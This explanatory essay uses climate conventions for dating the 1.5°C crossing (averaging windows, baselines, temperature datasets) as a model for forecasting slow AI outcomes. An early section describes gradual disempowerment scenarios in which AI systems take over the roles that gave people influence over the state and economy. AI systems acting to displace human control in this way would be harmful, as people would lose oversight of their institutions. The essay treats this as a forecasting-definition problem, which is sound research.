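# Climate threshold-crossing conventions as a precedent for slow AI outcomes

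## Why gradual outcomes need an agreed rule for when they have happened

A threshold-crossing convention is an agreed rule for saying when a gradual change has passed a stated level. Climate scientists needed one because governments set a limit of 1.5°C on global warming, and temperature can rise above that limit for a month or even a year and then drop back. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem with at least two outcomes, the loss of work to AI systems and the slow loss of human influence over institutions. Either could be far advanced before anyone could put a date on it, and people might still disagree about whether it had happened.

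### Forecasting questions and how people settle them

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for settling it, called resolution criteria. These define what counts as a yes, and by what date, and they usually name a resolution source, which is the dataset, publication or body whose statement settles the question. People answer with probabilities, which are worth collecting only if somebody can later compare them with what happened. A 70% forecast is compatible with either result, so it takes many settled questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ask for criteria that leave little room for discretion, definitions that err on the side of pedantry, and a fallback in case the chosen data source stops being published.

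The question "Will an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strike within 200 kilometres of Tokyo before 2030?" easily meets most of these demands. An earthquake happens at a known time, instruments around the world record it, and the US Geological Survey publishes its magnitude and location soon afterwards. Seismologists sometimes revise a 7.0 to a 6.9, so a careful author specifies which figure counts, but little else needs to be added.

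A badly written rule can fail even for sudden events. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. The paper also describes the opposite fault, in a question about a North Korean missile launch. The criteria were clear, but they required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, the confirmation never came, and the question settled as "no".

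Deciding whether a slow change has happened can be hard even when the questions are worded precisely. Metaculus recommends testing a question by asking whether a clairvoyant could give a definite answer, a check it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. One of its examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will the US decline as a world power?" A clairvoyant who could see all of 2050 would still have to ask what "decline" meant. Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Anyone can check each of these, but if two turn out yes and one no, somebody still has to decide whether the US has declined.

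### The five decisions in any rule

Even a clairvoyant who knew every fact could not say, without an agreed rule, when a gradual threshold had been crossed. The rule has to specify which indicator to use, which baseline to measure it from, how long to average over, which cause to count, and who declares the result.

When a lake shrinks over decades, the date by which it has lost half its water can depend on the indicator, the measured quantity used to show how far the change has gone. Surface area is easy to measure from satellite pictures, but volume is a more direct measure of how much water is lost. The two can reach the halfway mark years apart because the shallow bays dry out long before the deep basin does.

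A rule that a lake must fall to half its level also has to say which earlier level counts. Using the level in its wettest year gives an earlier date than using its average level in the 1950s. The baseline is easy to forget and hard to add later, when everyone can see whom each choice would favour. Governments had this problem with climate finance. At COP30, the 2025 United Nations climate conference, they promised to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035. A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, they could not agree on the figure they were tripling from, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

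The rule needs an average because the lake also rises after a wet winter. If a single day below the mark is enough, the first dry September will meet the rule, even though the lake may be back above the mark by spring. A result based on a ten-year average is much less likely to reverse, but it comes late.

Cause matters only for some questions. Someone asking whether the fishery will survive doesn't need to know why the lake lost water. But working out what irrigation did to the lake requires estimating what the water level would have been without irrigation. That level is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause in question, so no instrument can measure it.

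Last, somebody has to announce the result. A water authority that sells irrigation rights may be slow to announce it, and a campaign group may be quick. The named body may also say nothing, as the North Korean question shows.

The five decisions depend on one another. An indicator that fluctuates a lot needs to be averaged over a longer period, and who makes the declaration matters more when the cause is disputed.

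### Two slow outcomes from AI

AI displacement is the loss of jobs, hiring or pay caused by AI doing work that people did. Suppose an insurance company with forty claims processors buys an AI system that drafts most of the decisions. The company dismisses nobody but stops replacing people who leave, and six years later eleven people do the work. The displacement didn't happen on any particular day in those six years, and if insurance sales also fell, some of the jobs would have gone anyway.

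The same difficulty is larger across a whole economy. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned, contains one serious attempt at a definition. It measures how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce the kinds of output that all work in 2023 was meant to produce, or close substitutes. Ordering screens in a McDonald's count as automating a waiter's work, even though a waiter might be more attentive. The result depends heavily on using 2023 as the baseline. According to a note in the list, machines have already taken over more than 99% of labour if the comparison is with the time when most people farmed.

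According to the list, settling such a question might take a small research project. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take more than about fifteen minutes of its staff's time. One question on the list, about how long the world would take to go from 15% of labour automated to 60%, is marked as one that may be impossible or too difficult to settle. For questions with no resolution source, the proposal is a "resolution council", a panel that would give its considered opinion.

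Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the roles that gave people that influence. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose discussion of the state suggests a scenario in which a country gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits instead of wages. Elections take place on schedule and the winners take office, but ministers rely on AI systems to draft legislation and even to tell them what the law is. Because the treasury no longer depends on citizens having jobs, the government loses little by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. Whether AI would bring this about is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques these gradual scenarios.

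*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people might stay numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while their effective influence disappeared. It would be hard to say when this had happened in a country, because the facts that are easiest to check would all look normal: elections would be held, and a human would sign the laws. The paper reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of regaining their influence. This makes the outcome even harder to date, because nobody can observe on a given day that something will never return.

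The two outcomes are connected, but one can occur without the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places the displacement of human labour on the path to a gradual loss of control, as an event that can cause people to lose their autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people live comfortably on capital income or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. Household income statistics would not show that loss of influence.

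People want forecasts of both outcomes because the useful responses take years. Governments plan retraining and unemployment insurance well ahead, and students choose a profession a decade before they become good at it. People also want forecasts of disempowerment because a judgment made after the fact may come too late to act on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority, and calls for a formal framework that would clearly define the concept, at least for military systems. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the key thresholds among their open research questions. So for now, a forecaster who gives a probability of gradual disempowerment by 2040 is partly guessing how other people will define it.

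### The Paris temperature goal

Climate negotiators set a threshold before agreeing on a rule for when it has been crossed. In Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement* (2015), governments undertook to keep the world's average temperature "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to try to stop the rise at 1.5°C. This wording does not fully settle any of the five decisions. It uses global average temperature as the indicator without specifying a dataset, and does not say which years count as "pre-industrial". It also sets no averaging period, gives no instruction on separating human from natural warming, and names no body to announce a crossing. Article 1, which covers definitions, carries over those of the 1992 climate convention and adds three, for "Convention", "Conference of the Parties" and "Party".

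Scientists filled part of the gap by custom. In Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?*, Chris Hewitt of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, says people generally accept 1.5°C as a long-term average, but the agreement gives no more detail on how to measure it. The article also reports that the WMO had convened about ten experts to find a single method. The usual convention is a twenty-year average. POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level*, a 2026 briefing for the UK Parliament, treats a twenty-year average above 1.5°C as the point at which the world has reached the Paris threshold. It treats a single month above 1.5°C as weather, a single year as an early signal, and five years as growing evidence. The first calendar year above 1.5°C was 2024.

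News reports do not all follow the customary definition of a breach of the 1.5°C target. In November 2025, The Independent's *Climate leaders are talking about 'overshoot' into warming danger zone* defined a breach as a ten-year average above the target. The same month, Hindustan Times' *1.5°C target out of bounds, overshoot likely in next few years* (2025) used an average over twenty to thirty years. In January 2026, Arab News' *2025 among world's three hottest years on record, WMO says* referred to "a decades-long average", which is too vague to settle when a breach has happened. In November 2026, the headline of Clark's newspaper column, *Earth has surpassed global warming targets* (2026), said that Earth "has surpassed" the targets, but the column itself said that it soon would. These are careless phrasings more than scientific disputes, but a rule in the treaty text would have made them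 easy to correct.

In 2023, Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and his colleagues pointed out in *Nature* that nobody had formally agreed how to define the current level of warming for the Paris goal. Betts feared this would cause "distraction and confusion" at the worst moment, the University of Exeter reported. *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2024) argued that the date when warming reaches 1.5°C matters because that level will be a key marker in global policy.

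Governments have still not declared that warming has crossed 1.5°C. In September 2026, when long-term warming was about 1.4°C, the UN called the crossing imminent and unavoidable, according to The Straits Times' *Nations grapple with loss of 1.5 deg C target* (2026). Two months later, negotiators at COP31 had a draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), that expressed deep concern that peak warming "is projected to exceed 1.5°C". The conference closed without adopting it, Mail & Guardian reported.

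### What a precedent can show

Climate science offers many useful precedents for deciding when a gradual outcome has happened. Researchers have tried long averages, fixed baselines, graded verdicts, estimates of cause and expert votes, and have publicly debated the faults of each. A precedent shows only that a rule worked under conditions that can be specified, not that those conditions hold for another subject such as AI.

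A long average suits global temperature because it removes most of the effect of temporary changes and leaves the trend. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, can temporarily raise global temperature by 0.1 to 0.2°C, according to POST. But if engineers diverted the river feeding the shrinking lake, the water level would fall within a few years and stay down. There would be no noise worth removing, and a twenty-year average would spread the sudden loss across two decades. The official figure would still show a half-full lake long after the water had gone.

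A baseline works only if somebody was keeping records before the change began. The temperature goals in the 2015 treaty can be measured against the nineteenth century because people were already reading thermometers then, for unrelated reasons. If nobody measured a lake in the 1950s, no agreement reached today can make the 1950s its baseline. Averaging measurements over time might still work well for that lake, so each part of the climate convention needs to be checked separately before anyone applies it elsewhere.

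## The 1.5°C limit: averaging over twenty years and knowing late

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the main climate statistics, estimates that 2024 was 1.51°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average and 2025 was 1.39°C warmer, each ±0.13°C. A rule based on single calendar years would have required a declaration in January 2025 that the 1.5°C limit had been crossed and a retraction a year later, even though the underlying warming never stopped.

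### Why single years mislead

Natural variation can put a single year's temperature 0.2°C or slightly more above or below the long-term level, according to the preprint *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026). The world is now warming by about 0.27°C a decade, so a swing of 0.2°C equals more than seven years of warming.

Much of the swing comes from El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña. A strong El Niño helped to heat 2023 and 2024. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C above the level of warming caused by human activity. The year 2022 was 0.06°C below it. In 2025 there was a weak La Niña and the temperature almost exactly matched the human-induced level, so the fall from 2024 was mostly a return to normal.

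Large volcanic eruptions have the opposite effect, cooling the world for a few years by throwing up particles that reflect sunlight. El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991 both erupted within the twenty years around the date when warming passed 0.5°C, so that crossing is still hard to date.

Depending on the measure, one could argue that warming passed 1°C as early as 1998 or as late as 2015. In HadCRUT5, a temperature record that the Met Office and the University of East Anglia produce, the 20-year average passed 1°C at the end of 2010. But many days were already above 1°C in 1998, a big El Niño year. No year before 2015 had more than half of its days above 1°C, and every year since then has had well over half.

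### The two IPCC definitions

At the COP27 conference in 2022, governments said that the Paris temperature goal "is assessed over a period of decades", but did not specify how many. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had used two numbers.

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming used a 30-year average of human-induced warming, centred on the present. Half of that period lies in the future, so the report assumed that the recent trend would continue. In annual updates using this method, Forster and colleagues fit a straight line to the last fifteen years of human-induced warming and extend it. The average of a straight line over any period equals its value at the midpoint, so as long as the trend is straight, the 30-year average equals the line's present value. The future half of the period adds only the assumption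 that the trend will continue.

The Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 used a centred 20-year mean, which dates the crossing to the midpoint of the first twenty-year period whose average warming reaches 1.5°C. The report counted temperature change from all causes, whereas the special report counted only the human-caused part. The IPCC designed this definition for climate projections, where it is convenient because a simulation that runs to 2100 already contains the ten years after a crossing. In the real world, observers have to wait for those ten years of data. This delay between a crossing and its confirmation under the agreed rule is the detection lag.

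Both definitions therefore depend on future temperatures, as Forster and colleagues point out, so neither report could use its definition to determine current warming from measurements alone. The special report extrapolated. The Sixth Assessment Report, which gave climate science its 20-year rule, instead used the average of the previous ten years for the present, which was 1.07°C of human-induced warming for 2010–2019.

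A shorter window would reduce the lag. Thorne and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Blair Trewin of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which found that a 10-year average is only slightly more uncertain than a 30-year one. Tradition is also part of the reason for the longer averages. Meteorologists have used thirty years as the standard length for describing a climate since 1935.

### A worked example of the lag

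Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, warming would cover the remaining 0.13°C to 1.5°C in 4.8 years, reaching the limit in the spring of 2030 if counted from the middle of 2025. They give the date as "around the year 2030".

With the same numbers, the 20-year rule needs a window centred on the spring of 2030, which runs from the spring of 2020 to the spring of 2040. Nobody can calculate the full average from measurements until that window closes. If warming continued at the same rate, the long-term level would be about 1.77°C when the rule confirmed that it had passed 1.5°C. Thorne and colleagues note that policies also take several years, up to a decade, to have a real effect on emissions. A government that waited for confirmation before tightening its policies would see the first results around 2045 or 2050.

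The 2030 date is uncertain. The likely range for the rate of warming, 0.2 to 0.4°C a decade, puts the crossing between late 2028 and 2032. Uncertainty about the present level of warming matters much more. The range is 1.1 to 1.7°C, so the world may have already crossed the limit, or may not cross it until about 2040. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about how warm the nineteenth century was.

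An average of past years is the obvious way to avoid waiting, but it reads low whenever temperature is rising. Suppose the temperature in year *t* is *a* + *rt*, a straight line with a yearly rise of *r*. The average of the last *N* years is then

*a* + *r*(*t* − (*N* − 1)/2),

which is lower than the current value by *r*(*N* − 1)/2. With *N* = 10 and *r* = 0.027°C, the shortfall is 0.12°C. The published figures behave almost exactly like this. Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, which is 0.13°C below the single-year figure of 1.37°C. The average of the last twenty years would read about 0.26°C low.

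The ten-year average would not reach 1.5°C until the decade ending in about 2035. Defining a breach as a ten-year average above 1.5°C, as The Independent did in 2025, would therefore delay the announcement until about five years after warming had passed that level. The average falls short of the current level by a predictable amount, which can be added back, and Trewin proposed such a correction for an 11-year average. But he based its size on the warming since 1970, so it holds only while the rate stays the same. If warming slowed, the corrected figure would be too high.

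### Estimating the present level without waiting

A real-time estimate approximates the current long-term level before the full averaging period is over. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Betts and colleagues proposed averaging the last ten years of measurements with forecasts for the next ten. The result is a 20-year mean, like the IPCC's, that scientists can update every January.

Observed temperatures averaged 1.26°C over 2016–2025. If the next ten years are 0.27°C warmer on average, they will average 1.53°C, which gives a rough estimate of 1.40°C for the full twenty years. Because forecasts make up only half of the twenty-year average, an error of 0.1°C in them changes the estimate by 0.05°C, or about two years of warming.

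The forecasts can come from several sources. Every year the WMO collects predictions from models that start from the current state of the ocean and atmosphere. The models run for ten years, but the WMO publishes only the first five, now 2026 to 2030. Another source is projections that start further back, keeping only the runs that have matched observations so far. Thorne and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 simulated futures from a British set of projections. They kept the 100 closest to both the observed average for 2015–2024 and the temperature of 2024, and used them to forecast the next ten years.

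Government action on emissions hardly affects such an estimate over ten years. Betts and colleagues calculated the current level of warming with three different emissions paths and got answers within 0.02°C of one another. Differences in emissions take around twenty years to stand out from natural variation in global temperature.

Estimating human-induced warming is a second way to avoid the lag. Forster and colleagues use three attribution methods, which combine the temperature record with estimates of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, air pollution, the sun and volcanoes. They then average the middle estimates from the three methods. This requires no data from future years, because the result depends on causes already at work. It is also much steadier than the measured temperature. An unusually hot or cold year shifts the estimate by only about as much as one ordinary year of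 warming does.

The weakness of this approach is that estimates for past years get revised. In 2018, the IPCC's special report put human-induced warming in 2017 at 1.0°C. Forster and colleagues recalculated the same year with current data and methods and got 1.12°C. The difference equals more than four years of warming at today's rate, so someone who had used the 2018 figure to settle a close question might have reached a different answer with the revised one.

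The Copernicus Climate Change Service, which monitors the climate for the European Union, publishes a simpler projection. It draws a straight line through the past thirty years of temperatures and extends it to 1.5°C. In 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the line reached 1.5°C in March 2045. It now does so in about 2030, so the projected date has moved about fifteen years earlier in eleven years. e-mc2.gr's *2025 Wasn't the Hottest Year on Record* reports that Copernicus considers a long-term breach likely by the end of this decade, more than ten years sooner than predictions suggested during the negotiations. Extending a line is a reasonable way to project warming if the rate stays the same, but the rate changed, and nothing in the 2015 line indicated that it would.

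### Testing the methods against each other

Thorne and colleagues, including Betts and Forster, carried out the most thorough comparison of these methods so far. The 71 variants they examined included moving averages, fitted curves, simple models of the Earth's energy balance, attribution methods and the mixtures of past and forecast years.

For each past year, a method could use only the data up to that year, and its answer was compared with the 20-year mean that became available ten years later. Thorne and colleagues stress that using this mean as the benchmark does not make it the correct definition. The benchmark favours methods that resemble it, and a different one could have produced a different ranking.

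The first test used the measured record. Forty variants passed, with a typical error below 0.06°C. The average of the past ten years failed, and so did a single straight line fitted to the whole record since 1850. Of the forty that passed, 46% dated the 1°C crossing to within a year of the true date and 70% to within two years.

The second test used simulated futures, one in which strong emissions cuts make temperatures level off and another in which warming accelerates. Methods that assume a steady trend did badly in both, overstating the warming after it levelled off and identifying crossings too late when it sped up. Only 24 variants remained. For the third test, Thorne and colleagues used sixty simulations with randomly timed volcanic eruptions modelled on the ice-core record. The 1.5°C crossing in these simulations fell between 2027 and 2052, depending on the eruptions and other natural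 variation.

They then combined the best methods, seven for actual warming and two for human-induced warming. At the end of 2024, actual long-term warming was 1.40°C (range 1.23 to 1.58°C) and human-induced warming was 1.34°C (range 1.18 to 1.50°C). They concluded that it was "unlikely" that actual warming had passed 1.5°C by then, and "very unlikely" that human-induced warming had. Even with more than sixty specialists and every relevant dataset, they expressed both conclusions as probabilities rather than a plain yes or no.

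The paper was still a preprint in July 2026, though one referee had recommended publication after minor revisions. The sharpest objection in the public discussion was about which warming to count. In a comment on the preprint, Annika Högner, Verena Kain and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner argued that the treaties already largely settle this in favour of human-induced warming alone, because the 1992 climate convention defines climate change as change caused by people and the Paris Agreement adopts that definition. They worried that offering two figures would confuse policymakers. The preprint also gives the case for counting actual warming, since that is what affects crops and coastlines.

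The dispute is currently about 0.06°C, roughly two years of warming. It would matter far more after a large volcanic eruption, because actual warming might then stay below 1.5°C for several years after human-induced warming had passed it. If the rule didn't specify which of the two counted, both sides would have a good argument.

### What one hot year can tell us

The first year above 1.5°C may be good evidence about where the 20-year mean is heading, even if one year cannot establish that the limit has been crossed.

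*A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within …* (Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler, 2025) starts with thresholds that the world has already passed. For each threshold from 0.6°C to 1.0°C, in steps of 0.1°C, the first single year above it fell inside the first twenty-year period whose average reached the same level. The paper then checks whether climate models behave the same way at 1.5°C, using one run from each model and leaving out models whose warming between 1981 and 2014 didn't fit the observations.

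Under a middle emissions path, the one closest to current policies, the first year above 1.5°C fell inside the twenty-year period in all 26 models. Under two paths with stringent cuts, it fell inside the period in 75% and 73% of the models. Bevacqua and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as real probabilities, because the available models are not a random sample of possible climates. On the most ambitious path, a year above 1.5°C doesn't make it very likely that the twenty-year average will ever reach 1.5°C.

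To see why the pattern holds, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial temperature series for each combination of trend and year-to-year variation. The first hot year almost certainly falls inside the twenty-year period when the trend is strong and the variation is small, but when the trend is weak, a chance hot year can come long before the period starts. Given today's trend and variation, warming after the first hot year would have to slow to about 0.005°C a year, a fifth of the recent rate, before the probability of that year falling inside the period dropped to around 50%.

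Bevacqua and colleagues say explicitly that the world crosses 1.5°C at the midpoint of the twenty-year period, ten years after entering it. If 2024 lies somewhere in the period, the period began between 2005 and 2024, and the midpoint falls between about 2015 and 2034. A crossing in 2030 would fit, since its period would have begun in 2020. The study is a useful warning that the impacts associated with 1.5°C may be starting, but it adds little to the other methods' more precise estimates of the crossing date.

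Alex Cannon, a Canadian government climate scientist, made a much stronger claim in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold* (2025). In climate simulations, the first run of twelve consecutive months above 1.5°C usually comes after the long-term average has passed that level, presumably because even the coolest month has to exceed it. Such a run had just occurred in the real world, so Cannon inferred that the centred 20-year mean had probably already passed 1.5°C in 2024.

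That claim is hard to reconcile with the measurements. The twenty years centred on the end of 2024 run from 2015 to 2034. The first ten averaged 1.24°C, according to last year's edition of the *Indicators*. For all twenty to average 1.5°C, the years from 2025 to 2034 would have to average 1.76°C, more than half a degree above the decade before. At the current rate of warming, they would average about 1.51°C, and the first of them, 2025, was only 1.39°C. The required average would be somewhat lower using temperature records that run warmer, but warming would still have to speed up a lot.

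The most likely weak point is how well the simulations match the recent past. Both studies use simulations that follow emissions scenarios starting in 2015 and leave out some later events, including the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption and the switch to cleaner shipping fuel, which removed pollution that had been cooling the planet. If any of these helped make 2023 and 2024 so hot, twelve hot months could come earlier in the real world than in the models. Bevacqua and colleagues discuss this problem and think it has little effect on their result, which has a margin of years, but Cannon's result has a smaller margin.

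Thorne and colleagues turned Cannon's reasoning into a running estimate, which was one of only four methods out of 56 that gave a value above 1.5°C at the end of 2024. All four were noisy, and some methods of this kind had briefly crossed earlier thresholds and then dropped back. Cannon is also a co-author of that paper, which estimates 1.40°C.

Bevacqua and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that people will be able to confirm a warming level with confidence only in hindsight, citing *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, a 2024 preprint by Jackson, Schleussner and colleagues. In some of Bevacqua's simulations, the first hot year comes before the twenty-year period begins, mainly when warming slows. Unlike Cannon's study, Bevacqua's does not conflict with the real-time estimates.

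### The latest figures

Copernicus, whose figures run a little warmer than those of Forster and colleagues, put warming at 1.48°C in 2023, 1.6°C in 2024 and 1.47°C in 2025. The three years averaged about 1.52°C, which is above 1.5°C, although two of them were below it.

None of this changes the 20-year mean by much. One year makes up a twentieth of the average, so even a year 0.2°C above the trend raises it by only 0.01°C. Anyone who asks how warm the world is can still get quite different numbers, depending on the definition:

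| What the figure measures | Period | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Average human-induced warming over ten years (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Average observed temperature over ten years (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 1.26°C |
| Estimate of the centred 20-year mean (Thorne and colleagues) | end of 2024 | 1.40°C |
| Human-induced warming in one year (Forster and colleagues) | 2025 | 1.37°C |
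| Observed temperature of one year (e-mc2.gr, from Copernicus) | 2024 | 1.6°C |

The lowest and highest of these are 0.36°C apart, or about thirteen years of warming at the current rate. Most of the difference comes from the choice of years, so someone who cites the first row and someone who cites the last may well agree about every thermometer reading.

### What the twenty-year rule needs

The real-time estimates are what make the 20-year rule usable, because they let people act on a provisional answer while the official one is ten years away. They work well in some conditions and poorly in others. Thorne and colleagues measured this by checking how often one of their combined estimates came close to the true date of the 1.5°C crossing in simulated futures:

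| Simulated future | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid warming | 56% | 85% | 100% |
| Middle emissions path | 55% | 84% | 99% |
| Strong cuts, temperature levels off near 1.5°C | 21% | 39% | 76% |
| Middle path in a second model, no large eruptions | 54% | 87% | 100% |
| The same model with random large eruptions | 30% | 55% | 89% |

Dating the crossing depends most on a steady warming trend. An error of a few hundredths of a degree moves the date by a year or two when warming is fast, but if temperature levels off close to the limit, the same error can move it by a decade or determine whether a crossing is identified at all. The date is therefore hardest to establish if climate policy succeeds.

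The noise also has to be small compared with the trend. Bevacqua and colleagues put the typical year-to-year variation at 0.084°C, which is about three years of warming. Averaging twenty independent years would cut that to about 0.02°C, less than one year's warming. The real reduction is smaller because a warm ocean can stay warm for years, so the years are not fully independent. A quantity whose year-to-year variation equaled twenty years of trend would need a far longer average, which would lengthen the detection lag.

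Finally, people need a model of the near future that they trust enough to fill in the half of the twenty-year window that hasn't happened yet. Climate scientists can test their models on past crossings, at 0.5°C and 1°C. Warming is also unusually predictable over the next ten years, because past emissions largely determine it and the models only have to be right about a slow physical system. The main exception is large volcanic eruptions, which nobody can forecast. In simulations that included them, almost every method performed poorly around the time of a large eruption.

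## Choosing the pre-industrial baseline and the temperature dataset

The date when warming crosses 1.5°C depends on the baseline, which is usually the average temperature of 1850–1900. If scientists lowered that baseline by 0.1°C, the crossing would come almost four years earlier at the current rate of warming. The date also depends on which global temperature record they use, because the records differ by nearly 0.1°C.

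### Why 1850–1900 is the usual baseline

Scientists use 1850–1900 as the baseline because it is the earliest period with enough thermometers, on land and on ships, to estimate a global average. Human influence had already begun by then, and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air had risen from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 286 in 1850 (Forster 2026, *Supplement of Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*). Forster and colleagues call 1850–1900 a proxy for pre-industrial times and think a little warming probably happened between 1750 and 1850.

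Several volcanic eruptions cooled the 1880s and 1890s, which may have cancelled out the early warming. Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues (2017) point out in *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature since the Preindustrial Period* that the true pre-industrial temperature could therefore be slightly above or below the 1850–1900 average.

The final draft of the IPCC's 2013 report called 1850–1900 "pre-industrial", but governments deleted the word when they met to approve the text. Two years later, governments used the word in the Paris Agreement.

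### Rival baselines

Hawkins and colleagues argue that 1720–1800 is the best pre-industrial baseline on physical grounds. Before 1720, the sun was unusually weak and several large tropical volcanoes erupted. After 1800, the sun weakened again, Tambora erupted in 1815, and greenhouse gases began to rise slightly. Between 1720 and 1800, natural influences on the climate were close to today's, although volcanic activity was slightly lower than normal.

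Very few people measured temperature in the eighteenth century, so the researchers estimated the global average indirectly. They worked out how strongly temperature since 1850 had responded to greenhouse gases, air pollution, the sun and volcanoes, and used that relationship to estimate temperatures back to 1765. They also looked at climate-model simulations of the last thousand years and long local records such as central England's, which starts in 1659. Central England covers 0.005% of the Earth's surface, but since 1850 its temperature has risen and fallen with the global average over decades, so they scaled the older English readings to estimate global temperature.

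Scaling assumes that English and global temperatures were related in the same way before 1850 as afterwards, which nobody can check. The result also depends on the years chosen. The 1720s and 1730s were unusually warm in England, so averaging from 1720 gives 0.64°C of global warming up to 1986–2005, whereas averaging from 1765 gives 0.75°C. Estimates from the three climate models varied far more, from 0.51°C to 1.04°C, and Hawkins and colleagues gave them little weight, settling on a likely range of 0.55 to 0.80°C. They also judged that 1850–1900 was about 0.05°C warmer than 1720–1800, a statistically insignificant difference, and called the later period a reasonable substitute. Measuring warming from 1720–1800 instead would bring the 1.5°C crossing forward by about two years.

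Jarvis and Forster (2024), in *Estimated human-induced warming from a linear temperature and atmospheric CO2 relationship*, use CO2 to set the zero. When they plot each year's temperature since 1850 against that year's CO2 concentration, the points lie close to a straight line. They extend the line back to about 280 parts per million, the level in ice cores for the years 13 to 1700, and count warming from there. If *C* is the concentration and *b* the slope of the line, then

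warming = *b* × (*C* − 280).

This gives 1.49 ± 0.11°C of human-induced warming in 2023. The concentration that year was 419 parts per million, so *b* is about 0.011°C per part per million, and the same formula gives 0.06°C of warming by 1850. More common methods put human-induced warming in 2023 at 1.31°C above 1850–1900, which is lower by 0.18°C, or nearly seven years of warming.

Lancaster University's *Human-Induced Warming (HIW) 2025* argues for this baseline because 1850–1900 has the most uncertain temperature data and probably already contains some warming. But Jarvis and Forster fit their line to the same nineteenth-century readings, so their result still depends partly on that uncertain data. CO2 is also only one influence on temperature. Scimex's *Antarctic ice core data suggest we've probably already hit 1.5°C* reports that Jarvis and Forster consider a straight line good enough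 for the period since 1850 but accept that the relationship may not stay linear as warming continues.

A 2024 paper in *Nature Climate Change* by Malcolm McCulloch and colleagues found a much larger shift, using the skeletons of long-lived sponges from off Puerto Rico. The ratio of strontium to calcium in each layer depends on the water temperature when the layer formed, which gave them a 300-year record. They calibrated it against global sea temperatures since the 1960s and concluded that warming had begun in the 1860s and reached 1.7°C by 2020, about 0.5°C more than the IPCC's estimates. Other climate scientists replied that sponges from one part of the Caribbean cannot represent the whole planet. The central England record faces a similar objection, but Hawkins and colleagues could compare it with other records and a separate method, whereas the sponge estimate depends on a single place.

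If the sponge estimate were right, warming would have passed 1.5°C in the early 2010s, before governments adopted the limit. Today's temperature would be the same. Most research on how 1.5°C would affect reefs and crops measures warming from 1850–1900, so anyone who uses a cooler baseline also has to raise the amount of warming at which the same damage occurs.

### How researchers build a global temperature record

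Global temperature is calculated from local readings. Weather stations measure the air over land, and ships and buoys measure the water near the sea surface. Research groups convert the readings into differences from each place's normal temperature, arrange them on a grid, fill in the empty squares and take an average. The IPCC's method averages the northern and southern hemispheres separately and gives them equal weight, because the north has fewer empty squares and would otherwise count for too much.

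The groups differ most in how they fill the gaps. HadCRUT4, the predecessor of HadCRUT5, left them empty and gave 0.61°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005. When two other researchers filled the gaps in the same data, they got 0.65°C. Berkeley Earth, an independent research group in California, got 0.71°C. Leaving a gap empty amounts to assuming that the missing area warmed like the average of the rest, but the Arctic, where stations are scarce, has warmed much faster. Filling a gap also involves guessing, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate whatever the surrounding stations recorded.

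Another ambiguity arises because the observations combine air and water temperatures. Studies of climate impacts mostly use air temperature everywhere, which appears to have risen more than the combined measure. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that their estimate of past warming should probably be 0.05 to 0.10°C higher if governments meant air temperature, a difference equal to two to four years of warming.

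ERA5, the record that Copernicus uses, is a reanalysis. Its makers feed past observations into a weather model, which calculates temperatures for the whole globe, including places with no thermometer. But ERA5 begins in 1940, so it can't by itself show how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) describes the usual remedy: measure departures from the 1991–2020 average and add a constant 0.88°C for the warming before then.

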